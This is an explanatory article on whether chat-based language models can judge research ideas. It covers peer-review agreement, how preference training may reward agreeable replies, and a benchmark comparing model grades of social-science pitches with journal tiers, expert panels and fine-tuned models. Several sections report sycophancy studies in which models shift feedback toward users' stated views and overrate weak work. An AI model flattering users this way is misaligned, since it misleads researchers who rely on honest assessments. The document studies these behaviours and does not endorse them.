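# Can Language Models Judge Research Quality When Asked in Conversation?

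## What judging research quality involves, and what agreeableness could change

Researchers and students now put questions such as "Is this a good research idea?" to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These programs learn from a very large body of text and write replies to what users type. A general-purpose model that gets only instructions, with no extra training for the task, is called a prompted model, and nearly everyone who asks a chat assistant about a research plan is using one. People often complain that these models approve of too much. Testing that complaint first requires working out what users are asking when they ask whether a research idea is good.

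Suppose a doctoral student describes a plan to put up hand-washing reminders in half the wards of one hospital and count infections for a month. The plan is probably not sound, meaning able to answer its own question, because one hospital sees too few infections in a month to separate the effect of a reminder from luck. It is probably not new either, since other hospitals have very likely tried it. But the question is important, because infections kill patients, and the plan may well succeed, meaning that the reminders reduce infections. A reply of "yes, good idea" is therefore defensible on importance and likely success, but wrong on soundness and novelty. Studies of models as judges differ in which of these four qualities they test, and a good result on one is weak evidence of how a model would do on the others.

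### What stands in for quality

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) point out in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that AI has advanced fastest in scientific fields where results can be checked. A formal system can verify a proof, a test suite can run a piece of code, and experiments constrain the shape of a protein. No comparable check exists for whether an untested idea is worth pursuing. Researchers who want to score a model's judgment therefore compare it with a verdict that people have already given, called the reference label. This label may be a reviewer's score, a conference's decision to accept or reject, or the standing of the journal that published the work.

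All of these labels are stand-ins for research quality. Gong and colleagues use journal tiers and describe them as an institutional proxy, "not as ground-truth quality". Journals also judge finished papers with results, while someone asking about an idea has no results yet. Gong and colleagues object to citation counts, which look more objective, because citations take years to accumulate, reflect the prestige of the journal and the author's network, and aren't available to anyone deciding whether to pursue an idea. The labels also need not agree with one another. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* found no association between reviewers' recommendations at the German medical journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt* and how often other researchers later cited the papers.

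### How far human reviewers agree

Reviewers also disagree with each other, and the usual measure of this is Cohen's kappa. It discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Two reviewers who each reject half of 100 papers would agree on about 50 by chance. If they agree on 58 or 59, kappa is about 0.17, because that is 17% of the way from 50 to 100.

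The average kappa in real peer review is also 0.17. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, calculated it from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts, with a margin of error from 0.13 to 0.21. Kappa can be lower at a single journal. *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports a kappa of 0.11 for whether to reject a manuscript, based on 5,881 reviews at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. Since 28% of those reviews recommended rejection, two reviewers would agree about 60% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.11 means they agreed roughly 64% of the time.

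The *Deutsches Ärzteblatt* study argues that Cohen's kappa understates agreement and that other versions of the statistic would serve better, so these numbers may not show a broken process. The argument has some merit, because kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If two reviewers each reject only 10 papers in 100, chance alone gives agreement on 82, and a kappa of 0.17 then corresponds to agreement on 85, well above 58. But reviewers at that journal agreed substantially only about acceptance. Their lack of agreement about rejection matters here because a model that approves too much may be failing to recognise weak work.

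Committees agree with each other somewhat more than individual reviewers do. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent a sample of submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the organisers picked 170 of 1,678 submissions, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers in the final comparison, or 25.9%. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, they disagreed on 23.0%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). That is 35% less disagreement than chance would produce at that year's acceptance rate of 22.7%, which gives a kappa of about 0.35, twice the average for individual journal reviewers. Even so, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

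Disagreement among reviewers limits what a test of a model can show. A model that matches one reviewer's verdict only slightly better than chance may be doing about as well as a second reviewer. But if people accept a quarter of the papers and a model approves nine in ten, random disagreement among reviewers cannot explain the gap, because random errors fall in both directions.

### Ranking work and setting the bar

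Matching the reviewers on each paper is a different skill from approving the right share of papers. Discrimination is how well a judge's verdicts separate better work from worse, regardless of how lenient the judge is. The threshold is how good work must seem before the judge approves it, so a lenient judge has a low threshold.

In a hypothetical example, two judges review ten papers, five good and five weak. The lenient judge gives the good papers 8 or 9 out of 10 and the weak ones 6 or 7, and approves all ten because its threshold is anything above 5. The balanced judge cannot tell the good papers from the weak ones and approves five at random.

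| | Good papers approved | Weak papers approved | Correct verdicts | Good–weak pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge who ranks well | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 25 of 25 |
| Balanced judge who guesses | 2.5 of 5 on average | 2.5 of 5 on average | 5 of 10 on average | about half |

The lenient judge and the guesser are equally accurate. The guesser has a lower false-positive rate, the share of weak papers a judge approves, at 50% against 100%. But an editor could raise the lenient judge's threshold for approval to 7.5 and get all ten papers right, while no threshold would make the guesser accurate. Pairwise comparison, in which a judge picks the better of two papers instead of grading each alone, also reveals this difference. So knowing only that a model approved 80% of weak papers doesn't tell us whether it can distinguish good papers from weak ones. Statisticians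 have separate formulas for leniency and for this ability to distinguish, which become relevant for the research plans judged before any experiment.

### How preference training could reward agreement

One possible source of a low threshold is the way developers turn a language model into an assistant. Preference training means training a model towards the answers that people, or a model of people's choices, rate higher. OpenAI set out a version that became standard in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how the company built its InstructGPT models in three steps:

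1. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote examples of good replies. OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on these, meaning that it trained the existing model further on examples of the task.
2. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences as a numerical score.
3. OpenAI trained the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where step 1 had left it.

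The second step breaks each ranking into pairs and adjusts the reward model to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the reply that the contractor preferred, y_l the other reply, and r the score. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The formula has no term for whether a reply is true, so the score goes up for whatever makes people choose a reply, which may be accurate criticism or praise.

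In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) examine how a slight preference for praise could grow into a strong habit. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for the recipe above.) They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and pairs of replies in which one endorses the belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that people choose the endorsing reply. If the average is above zero, and the formula fits people's choices, endorsing replies get a higher reward on average. In the idealised version of step 3, training then reweights every reply by a factor of e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly training pushes towards reward.

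Suppose people pick the agreeing reply 55% of the time. The gap in reward is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, and a model that started out agreeing half the time would agree 73% of the time at β = 5 and 88% at β = 10. If people slightly prefer correction instead, the same arithmetic makes the model agree less. Both happen in practice. Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of factual prompts, and the agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply out of many made the output more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

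An older experiment comes closest to a request for comments on research. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for feedback on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated each request with an added sentence in which the user claimed to like the text, to dislike it, to have written it, or not to have written it. They used GPT-4 to compare the new feedback with the original. The new feedback was often more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it, even though the text was the same.

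Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause of sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset of human preferences, had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, and fitted a model to predict which reply people had chosen. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

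Users prefer agreeable replies, which gives developers another reason to leave this behaviour in place. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Science*) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people rated sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality than replies that disagreed with them, and were 13% more inclined to come back. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". The conversations were about quarrels with friends and relatives. It is a plausible guess that the results extend to research advice, but a scientist with a reputation to protect may want criticism more than someone who has just had a family row.

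The newest check on preference data weakens the claim that people simply prefer replies that agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies from three sets of human preferences for how far they agreed with the user. In the set that Sharma and colleagues had also used, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The other two sets had gaps of 8.6 and 1.5 points. Ties were the most common outcome in all three sets, and the gap was often largest where the user was right and the reply should have agreed.

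The category in that analysis closest to a research idea is perhaps claims about the user's own actions and work that nobody can verify. The gap there was 8.6 points in one set, 7.9 in another and −1.5 in the third, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. These results only weakly support the view that people always reward flattery. Preference training could still make models more agreeable, though, because the third step can greatly enlarge a small gap. Agreement can also have other causes. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points across 14 models, which matters to anyone whose assistant keeps notes on them.

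### Sycophancy and leniency

All of this evidence concerns replies to a person who has shown a view or a stake. Sycophancy, as used here, means shifting an answer towards what the user believes, wants or has a stake in. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for it: the user gives a cue, the reply moves towards it, and the reply becomes less faithful to the evidence as a result. Most tests of models as judges of research don't meet the first condition, because the prompt contains an abstract or a plan and a grading scale, but no opinion. A model that approves weak work in such a test is lenient, meaning that it approves too readily whoever asks.

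Researchers can tell the two apart by holding the text fixed and varying the cue, as Sharma's group did. Suppose a model approves 80% of weak plans when the prompt is neutral and 90% when the user claims to have written them. Sycophancy accounts for the extra 10 points, but something else must explain the 80%.

The line is not always clear. Under Li and colleagues' rule, first-person wording that invites validation can count as a cue, so "Is my idea any good?" may already differ from "Is this idea any good?". Many researchers also use "sycophancy" more loosely. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and built a taxonomy broad enough to cover unearned praise of a user's work and lowered standards. They then surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. The experts recognised open flattery as sycophantic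 but were divided over softened feedback. Loose usage can lead to conflicting rankings. One benchmark in their review, which measures whether models give in to factual challenges, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while another, which measures validation in personal advice, ranks it as the least.

Preference training could still make a model lenient when the prompt is neutral. A model that has learned to praise the work of the people it talks to might keep doing so when nobody's feelings are involved. Gong and colleagues take roughly this view, citing earlier work for the claim that training on human preferences pushes models towards "agreeable, lenient assessments". The direct test would compare the same model before and after preference training, on prompts that contain no opinion. Without that comparison, a lenient verdict is equally compatible with other causes, such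 as the model having read far more published papers than rejected ones.

### Four explanations of a bad verdict

When a prompted model approves weak research, at least four things could have gone wrong, and each leaves different evidence. The four are not listed in order of frequency.

- The model has no discrimination: its verdicts do not separate good work from weak. It would then do no better than chance at pairwise comparison, and moving the bar would not help.
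- The threshold is too low. Weak work would get approval but also lower scores than good work, as with the lenient judge of the ten papers.
- The verdict gives way to the user. The same text would fare better when the user praises or claims it, and worse when the user runs it down.
- The model reaches an unfavourable verdict and then does not report it plainly. An ordinary answer, the free-form reply to a user's question, might spend three paragraphs on the promise of a study and mention its fatal flaw as something to consider. A forced verdict, where the reply has to be yes or no or one of a few grades, would then come out harsher than the ordinary answer.

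More than one of these can be true of the same model at once. Agreeableness could lower the model's threshold, shift its verdict in the user's favour or make its reply state the verdict less clearly. It would be unlikely to destroy the model's ability to rank research unless it pushed every score so close to the top of the scale that the differences disappeared. It would also cause errors only towards leniency, so it would not explain why a model rejected sound plans or dismissed new questions as old ones.

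## Social science ideas sorted into four quality tiers

Gong and colleagues, who defend journal tiers as a reference label, also built a test that can distinguish a judge who can't rank research from one who ranks it well but sets the bar too low. They prompted models to grade research ideas one at a time, then prompted some of the same models to choose the better of two. The models did little better than chance at grading but fairly well at choosing.

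The benchmark covers eight social sciences. Management has 120 ideas and is the only field where people also judged the ideas. Psychology, economics, communication, sociology, political science, public administration, and business and finance have 200 ideas each.

### How an article becomes a pitch

Every idea in the benchmark comes from a published article. Gong and colleagues used a language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, to rewrite each article as a paragraph of 120–150 words, which they call a research pitch. The pitch describes the phenomenon, what earlier research has missed, the research question, the general approach and the contribution the article claims. It leaves out detailed methods, full results, and the author and journal names. The team told the model not to improve anything, so that an underdeveloped idea would still look underdeveloped.

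One example comes from an article about job applicants who list video gaming on their CVs. According to the pitch, gaming may build useful skills, recruiters may think of gamers as lazy, and nobody has tested how recruiters react. The proposed experiment compares gaming with volleyball. But the last sentence gives the aim as highlighting a "disconnect between potential skill benefits and actual hiring biases", which reveals roughly what the study found. Some of the study's design also remains in the pitch. So these pitches contain a little more than a researcher would know before collecting any data.

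Gong and colleagues sorted 19 management journals into four tiers and had experts in the field confirm the list. The correct answer for each article is the tier of the journal that published it.

| Tier | Journals | How the main prompt describes the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | 6, including *Academy of Management Journal* and *Strategic Management Journal* | Strong on both novelty and usefulness |
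| Strong | 3: *Journal of Management*, *Personnel Psychology* and *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* | Clearly strong on one, reasonable on the other |
| Fair | 5, including *Leadership Quarterly* and *Journal of Organizational Behavior* | Incremental, with modest novelty or usefulness |
| Limited | 5, including *Journal of Business and Psychology* and *Journal of Managerial Psychology* | Lacks both novelty and usefulness |

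Even the "limited" pitches passed peer review at an established journal, so the benchmark tests whether a judge can tell very good published work from ordinary published work. It can't show how models rate ideas that no journal would publish.

### Why chance is 25%

The management test has 30 pitches in each of four tiers. Guessing at random will get a quarter of the 120 pitches right on average. Answering "strong" every time will also score 25%, with all 30 strong pitches right and the other 90 wrong, so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from guessing.

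A second measure, macro F1, can. For each tier it combines precision, the share of the judge's verdicts for that tier that are correct, with recall, the share of the tier's pitches that the judge puts there:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four tiers. The judge who always answers "strong" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25 for that tier, which gives an F1 of 0.4. The F1 for each of the other three tiers is 0, so the average is 0.1. The random guesser has a precision and recall of about 0.25 for every tier, so its macro F1 is also about 0.25.

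### How the frontier models graded

In March 2026, Gong and colleagues ran 11 reasoning models on the management pitches, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on its high reasoning setting. They told the models to take the perspective of a senior scholar, to be "direct and critical" in their judgments, not to search the web, and to answer with one word, the name of a tier. Each model graded every pitch eight times, and its score is its average accuracy over those attempts.

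The 11 models averaged 31.1%, which is about 37 correct pitches out of 120, or seven more than always answering "strong" would get right. Gemini did best at 38.8%, but some of its reasoning reproduced parts of the benchmark's content, which suggests that it had seen some of the articles. With only 120 pitches, the differences between models are uncertain, and none differed clearly from the group once the team corrected for the number of comparisons. The models were more accurate than random guessing, but their average macro F1 of 0.234 was slightly below what guessing would produce because they neglected whole tiers. Six of the 11 never used the lowest tier.

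The models neglected tiers in different ways. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in the "strong" tier. That alone capped its accuracy: if about 104 pitches get the same label, at most 30 of those labels can be right, and even a perfect record on the remaining 16 would bring the total to only 46, or 38%. GPT-5.2 crowded its verdicts into the two middle tiers, and so did the newer GPT-5.5, which the team added in May. Gemini used the full scale, but unevenly. Its precision and recall imply that it called about half of the pitches "fair" and only 6 of 115 "limited". (The other five pitches had no clear winner among its eight answers.)

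Combining models did not improve accuracy. The majority vote of four models (Gemini, Claude, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM-5) was right on 32.7% of the 104 pitches with a clear winner. Voting improves accuracy when judges make different mistakes, so these models probably made many of the same ones. A model's confidence did not indicate whether its answer was right either. The chat version of GPT-5.2 had almost total confidence in both its right and wrong answers, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 66 percentage points.

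Results in the other fields were broadly similar. GPT-5.5 graded about 32% of all 1,520 pitches correctly. Gemini graded 46.0% correctly in economics, well above its score in management.

### How editors and junior researchers did

An accuracy of 31.1% is low, but people found the task hard too. Gong and colleagues recruited 48 editors and editorial board members of leading management journals, and each graded eight pitches using the same criteria as the models. Their average accuracy was 36.2%. Fourteen got exactly two pitches right, which is the expected score from guessing, while nine got fewer and one got all eight.

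Pooling the experts' opinions helped a little. Each pitch had about three expert grades, and the majority verdict was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches where the vote wasn't tied. A second panel, made up of 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, gave 2,530 grades, about 21 per pitch. Individually, they were right 31.7% of the time on average, and their majority verdict was right on 40.8% of the 103 pitches without a tie. So the typical frontier model did about as well as a typical junior researcher and about 5 points worse than a typical editor. The best model's majority verdict was right 39.1% of the time, which was within the margin of error of both panels.

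The experts' performance may understate what careful reviewers can do, because half of them finished all eight pitches in about 15 minutes or less, which is under two minutes per pitch. But an expert's career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict their accuracy.

The experts rarely put the same pitch in the same tier. Fleiss' kappa, which measures exact agreement among more than two judges, was 0.047. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives credit for near misses, was 0.307. The experts therefore shared a rough sense of which pitches were better, but drew the lines between tiers in different places.

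People also avoided the ends of the scale. The table shows how often each judge used each tier. The figures for Gemini and the two panels are calculated from their precision and recall. GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model from 2025, and Qwen3-30B is a small model from Alibaba that anyone can download.

| Judge | Exceptional | Strong | Fair | Limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct distribution | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
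| Expert majority | 9% | 39% | 40% | 11% |
| Junior majority | 12% | 31% | 48% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 26% | 49% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 41% | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |

About 80% of the experts' majority verdicts fell in the two middle tiers, so experts' ratings cluster in the middle as chatbots' do. Taking a majority probably exaggerates this clustering, since a vote tends to favour the grades that are most popular overall. Unlike the experts, the models seldom used the bottom tier, and Qwen called almost everything exceptional. Gong and colleagues also found that when frontier models made mistakes, they were especially prone to overrate pitches.

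### Choosing between two pitches

The grading results could mean that the models can't distinguish an exceptional pitch from a limited one. To test this, Gong and colleagues drew 300 pairs of pitches from different tiers, using the same 120 pitches, and asked the models which pitch in each pair was stronger. The prompt contained no tiers or grading criteria. Half of the pairs came from neighbouring tiers, a third were two tiers apart, and the rest matched an exceptional pitch with a limited one.

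GPT-4.1, with no extra training, picked the pitch from the higher tier 76.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 High 78.7%. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on past publication outcomes reached 84.3%.

These overall scores combine very different results for different kinds of pair. Gong and colleagues report results for two of the three boundaries between neighbouring tiers. The figures for the third, between limited and fair, can be calculated by subtraction if each boundary has 50 pairs, as the design implies.

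| Pairs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 High | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited and fair | 88% | 86% | 84% | 88% |
| Fair and strong | 66% | 70% | 68% | 84% |
| Strong and exceptional | 54% | 50% | 56% | 64% |
| Two tiers apart | 79% | 86% | 85% | 89% |
| Three tiers apart | 90% | 86% | 94% | 92% |
| All 300 pairs | 76.0% | 77.3% | 78.7% | 84.3% |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of a model that could recognise the weakest pitches but did not give them the lowest grade, "limited". When it graded pitches singly, it scored 32.5% and never used that label. When it compared a limited pitch with a fair one, it chose the fair one 88% of the time, exactly as often as the version trained on thousands of past outcomes. This pattern fits a problem with the threshold for the lowest grade much better than an inability to tell weak pitches from better ones.

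All three prompted models looked much weaker at the top of the scale, where they were close to guessing when separating strong pitches from exceptional ones. Moving a threshold can't fix that. A researcher who wants to know whether a respectable idea could become an outstanding one would get little help from these models, however the researcher asked.

The pairwise test included only two of the 11 frontier models and left out Claude Opus 4.6, which had the most extreme grades. Its 87% could therefore reflect a badly placed threshold, poor discrimination or both. The 300 pairs reuse the same 120 pitches, about five times each on average, so the results are less certain than they would be with 300 independent pairs.

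### Why 31% and 77% are different kinds of score

The comparison test is easier than the grading test, so the jump from about 31% to about 77% shouldn't be read as a measure of how much better models get when they compare instead of grade. Chance is 25% for grading and 50% for comparing. Half of the pairs are at least two tiers apart, which makes them fairly easy. The grading test also counts near misses, such as calling an exceptional pitch "strong", as complete failures.

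A simple calculation shows that the same judge can score much higher when comparing two pitches than when naming each pitch's tier. Suppose the four tiers are equally spaced along a line, and the judge perceives each pitch's position with a random error that follows a bell curve. If the error is large enough that the judge gets only 69% of pairs from neighbouring tiers right, it will get about 84% right when the pitches are two tiers apart and 94% when they are three apart. These figures are very close to GPT-5.2 High's actual results of 69%, 85% and 94%. If the same judge names a tier for each pitch, using the best possible boundaries between tiers, it will be right about 46% of the time.

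A judge that gets 79% of pairs right shouldn't be expected to grade 79% of pitches correctly, but it should do better than the frontier models, which averaged 31.1% and reached 38.8% at best. The shortfall, about 7 points for the best model and 15 for the average, is roughly how much accuracy the models lost by putting the boundaries between tiers in the wrong places. This estimate is rough because the real tiers are unevenly spaced and most of the 11 models were not tested on pairs.

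### Does preference training explain the generous grades?

Gong and colleagues attribute both the frontier models' generous grades and their similar mistakes to preference training. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly by comparing the same model before and after that training.

The paper compares models before and after fine-tuning on journal outcomes. It calls the earlier versions "base models", a term that often means models with no training as an assistant. The two Qwen models, however, were "Instruct" versions, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and GPT-4.1 was a finished commercial product. The comparison shows that training on past outcomes can correct the grades, but it doesn't show what made them too generous.

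Sycophancy towards a particular user is an unlikely explanation, because the prompt contained no opinion from the user and no sign that the user had written the pitch. The models also had to answer with a single word, so they could not have hidden an unfavourable verdict in polite language. If agreeableness was responsible, it must have been a general leniency that persisted despite an instruction to be critical.

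The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. It defines "limited" research as lacking both novelty and usefulness and gives pseudo-problems as an example. That is a harsh description of an article in the *Journal of Business and Psychology*, and a model that applied it literally might reasonably avoid the label. The prompt also doesn't include the fact that a quarter of the pitches belong in each tier. The people in the study chose from gentler labels, which were "Top", "Top-", "Good" and, at the bottom, "Fair". Gong and colleagues renamed the tiers for the models because "Top" and "Top-" begin with the same unit of text, which makes the answers hard to tell apart automatically. The different labels make it harder to compare how readily people and models used the lowest tier.

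The supplement describes three versions of the prompt, which help to check this explanation:

- The expert version, used for the main results, defines novelty and usefulness at length and explains each tier in those terms.
- The simplified version has a sentence or two per tier. "Fair", for instance, means solid but incremental work.
- The journal version defines the tiers by well-known rankings of business journals, such as the *Financial Times* list of 50. "Limited" then simply means a journal with a rating of 2 or 3 in a British guide whose top ratings are 4 and 4*.

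Six of the frontier models answered all three versions of the prompt. The expert version gave the highest average accuracy and the simplified version the lowest, but the differences were not significant. The choice of prompt affected which tiers the models overused, but they still did not use all four well. This was true even of the journal version, which leaves out the harsh description of the lowest tier, so harsh wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The comparison is loose because the models answered the simplified and journal versions only once per pitch, while the results for the expert version combine several answers.

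The journal version also led models to list journals in their reasoning and search the pitch for signs of where it might have appeared. Gong and colleagues chose the expert version partly to avoid this.

The human results also suggest that preference training alone does not explain the reluctance to use the lowest tier. By majority vote, human editors put just 11% of pitches in that tier, when the correct share was about a quarter. Some of the reluctance seems to come from the task itself, and preference training may then have strengthened it in the models.

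### The dispute over journal tier

One objection to the benchmark is that a journal's standing is a poor proxy for the quality of an idea. Good ideas end up in modest journals because the data were thin or the writing was poor, and an ordinary idea can reach a leading journal through excellent execution. Where an article is published also depends on its reviewers and the editor's priorities, and journals may be biased against novel work. The pitches leave out most of what reviewers saw, so even a perfect judge of ideas would disagree with some of the labels.

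Gong and colleagues accept most of this, but they reply that the noise lowers every judge's score, so comparisons between judges are still fair. They also argue that a journal's standing reflects thousands of decisions over decades, so it is more stable than any one reviewer's opinion. In an earlier version of the paper, they went further and argued that where nobody can verify quality, long-run institutional consensus "is the operational definition of taste".

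The argument about noise is sound for random errors but works less well for systematic bias. If leading journals favour fashionable theories, a model trained on their decisions can learn to favour them too, while a prompted model will lose points for following its instructions to look for novelty and usefulness. The benchmark is therefore fairer for comparing prompted models with each other than with a fine-tuned one. The stronger claim, that consensus defines good taste, means a judge can never be right when the journals are wrong, so someone deciding whether to work for three years on an unfashionable idea has good reason to reject that definition.

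Another worry is that a pitch's topic may reveal its journal, so a judge could guess the tier by knowing what each journal publishes. A pitch about leadership is more likely than most to come from *Leadership Quarterly*, which is in the "fair" tier, and a pitch about corporate strategy may well come from *Strategic Management Journal*, which is in the top tier.

Gong and colleagues reply that they removed the journals' names and used a prompt that doesn't refer to particular journals. When they also shortened each pitch to a brief statement of the research question, their fine-tuned GPT-4.1 still scored 49.2%, compared with 55.0% on the full pitch. So the model did not depend on the longer description, but the short version still contains the topic. A better reply is that the same model, trained only on management, averaged 37.9% across the other seven fields, where the journals are mostly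 different. That is clearly above chance but 17 points below its score in management, so much of what it learned was specific to that field, possibly including which topics belong to which journals.

The same worry applies to the pairwise results for prompted models. Several of the lowest-tier journals are specialised, with titles such as *Journal of Personnel Psychology* and *Journal of Organizational Behavior Management*. Among comparisons between neighbouring tiers, models did best at telling limited pitches from fair ones. They may have been responding to narrow topics as well as weak ideas, and comparing pitches on the same topic would separate the two.

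## Longer reasoning compared with training on past decisions

Gong and colleagues tested whether language models that grade research pitches badly when prompted do better with longer reasoning or with training on a field's past publication decisions. Longer reasoning made almost no difference, while the training roughly doubled accuracy.

### Reasoning before the grade

Many current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often choose how much reasoning the models do. Gong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 grade all 1,520 pitches from the eight fields in two ways. With reasoning off, the model gave a tier label immediately, and the team took the most probable label. With reasoning set to high, the model reasoned through each pitch eight times. The immediate labels were right 32.3% of the time and the reasoned ones 31.2%.

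Longer reasoning clearly didn't help here, but the evidence that it does harm is weak. The margin of error on the difference runs from 0 to 2.3 points. Nearly half of the difference comes from management, which has only 120 pitches, and the difference across the other seven fields combined is 0.7 points. A newer model did help. In those seven fields, where both models got the same prompt, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.2 by 3.7 points when neither used reasoning.

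GPT-5.5 does gain from longer reasoning on a task with checkable answers, such as citing references that exist. According to *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), the share of verifiable references rose from 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high effort, averaged over 1,000 papers. But longer reasoning can't tell the model where a field draws the line between "strong" and "fair", because the pitch it is judging doesn't contain that information.

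### Fine-tuning on publication records

Training on past decisions can supply it. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each field, as follows:

1. They turned several thousand published articles into pitches like those in the benchmark and labelled each with its journal's tier. Management had 4,479 training pitches and the other fields between 2,094 and 5,593. None of them appear in the benchmark.
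2. The model reads the grading instructions and one pitch, and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, including the four labels.
3. Training then adjusts the model to make the correct label more probable.
4. After two to four passes through the training pitches, the model grades new ones. Its verdict is whichever of the four labels has the highest probability.

Step 3 makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over the training pitches:

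loss = −log P(correct label | instructions, pitch)

The loss is 1.39 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 25%, and 0.22 if it gives 80%. Only the label counts towards the loss, not the words of the pitch, and the training data never include a reason for the label. Training GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, costs only about $10 per field, and training Alibaba's Qwen3-4B takes one hour on a single graphics processor.

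| Field | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, high reasoning | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 31.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| Economics | 38.0% | 36.3% | 69.5% |
| Communication | 30.0% | 29.2% | 67.5% |
| Sociology | 32.0% | 31.9% | 65.5% |
| Management | 34.2% | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| Political science | 32.0% | 32.4% | 58.5% |
| Business and finance | 33.0% | 33.3% | 55.5% |
| Public administration | 28.5% | 27.8% | 55.0% |

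In management, the team fine-tuned four models, which scored from 55.0% (GPT-4.1, the largest) to 59.2% (Qwen3-4B, the smallest). All four beat the majority vote of journal editors, which scored 41.6%.

As a control, Gong and colleagues ran the same models without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version scored higher in all 24 comparisons (three models in eight fields), by 35 points on average. The models without fine-tuning scored between 22.5% and 31.5%. The gain probably overstates how much judgment the training added. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored exactly 25.0% in five of the eight fields, which suggests that it gave every pitch the same label and may still have been able to rank them.

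### Confidence after fine-tuning

The fine-tuned models' confidence also became informative. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its verdict a probability of 70%. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average those gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

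ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model grades 60 pitches with 50% confidence and gets 30 right, then grades 40 with 90% confidence and gets 28 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08.

Fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.092 over the eight fields, the lowest of the three fine-tuned models. The other two averaged between 0.13 and 0.14. The highest ECE for a fine-tuned model in any one field was 0.358, for Qwen3-4B in management, where it was also the most accurate model. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had an average ECE of 0.626. It was right about a third of the time, so its average confidence must have been around 95%.

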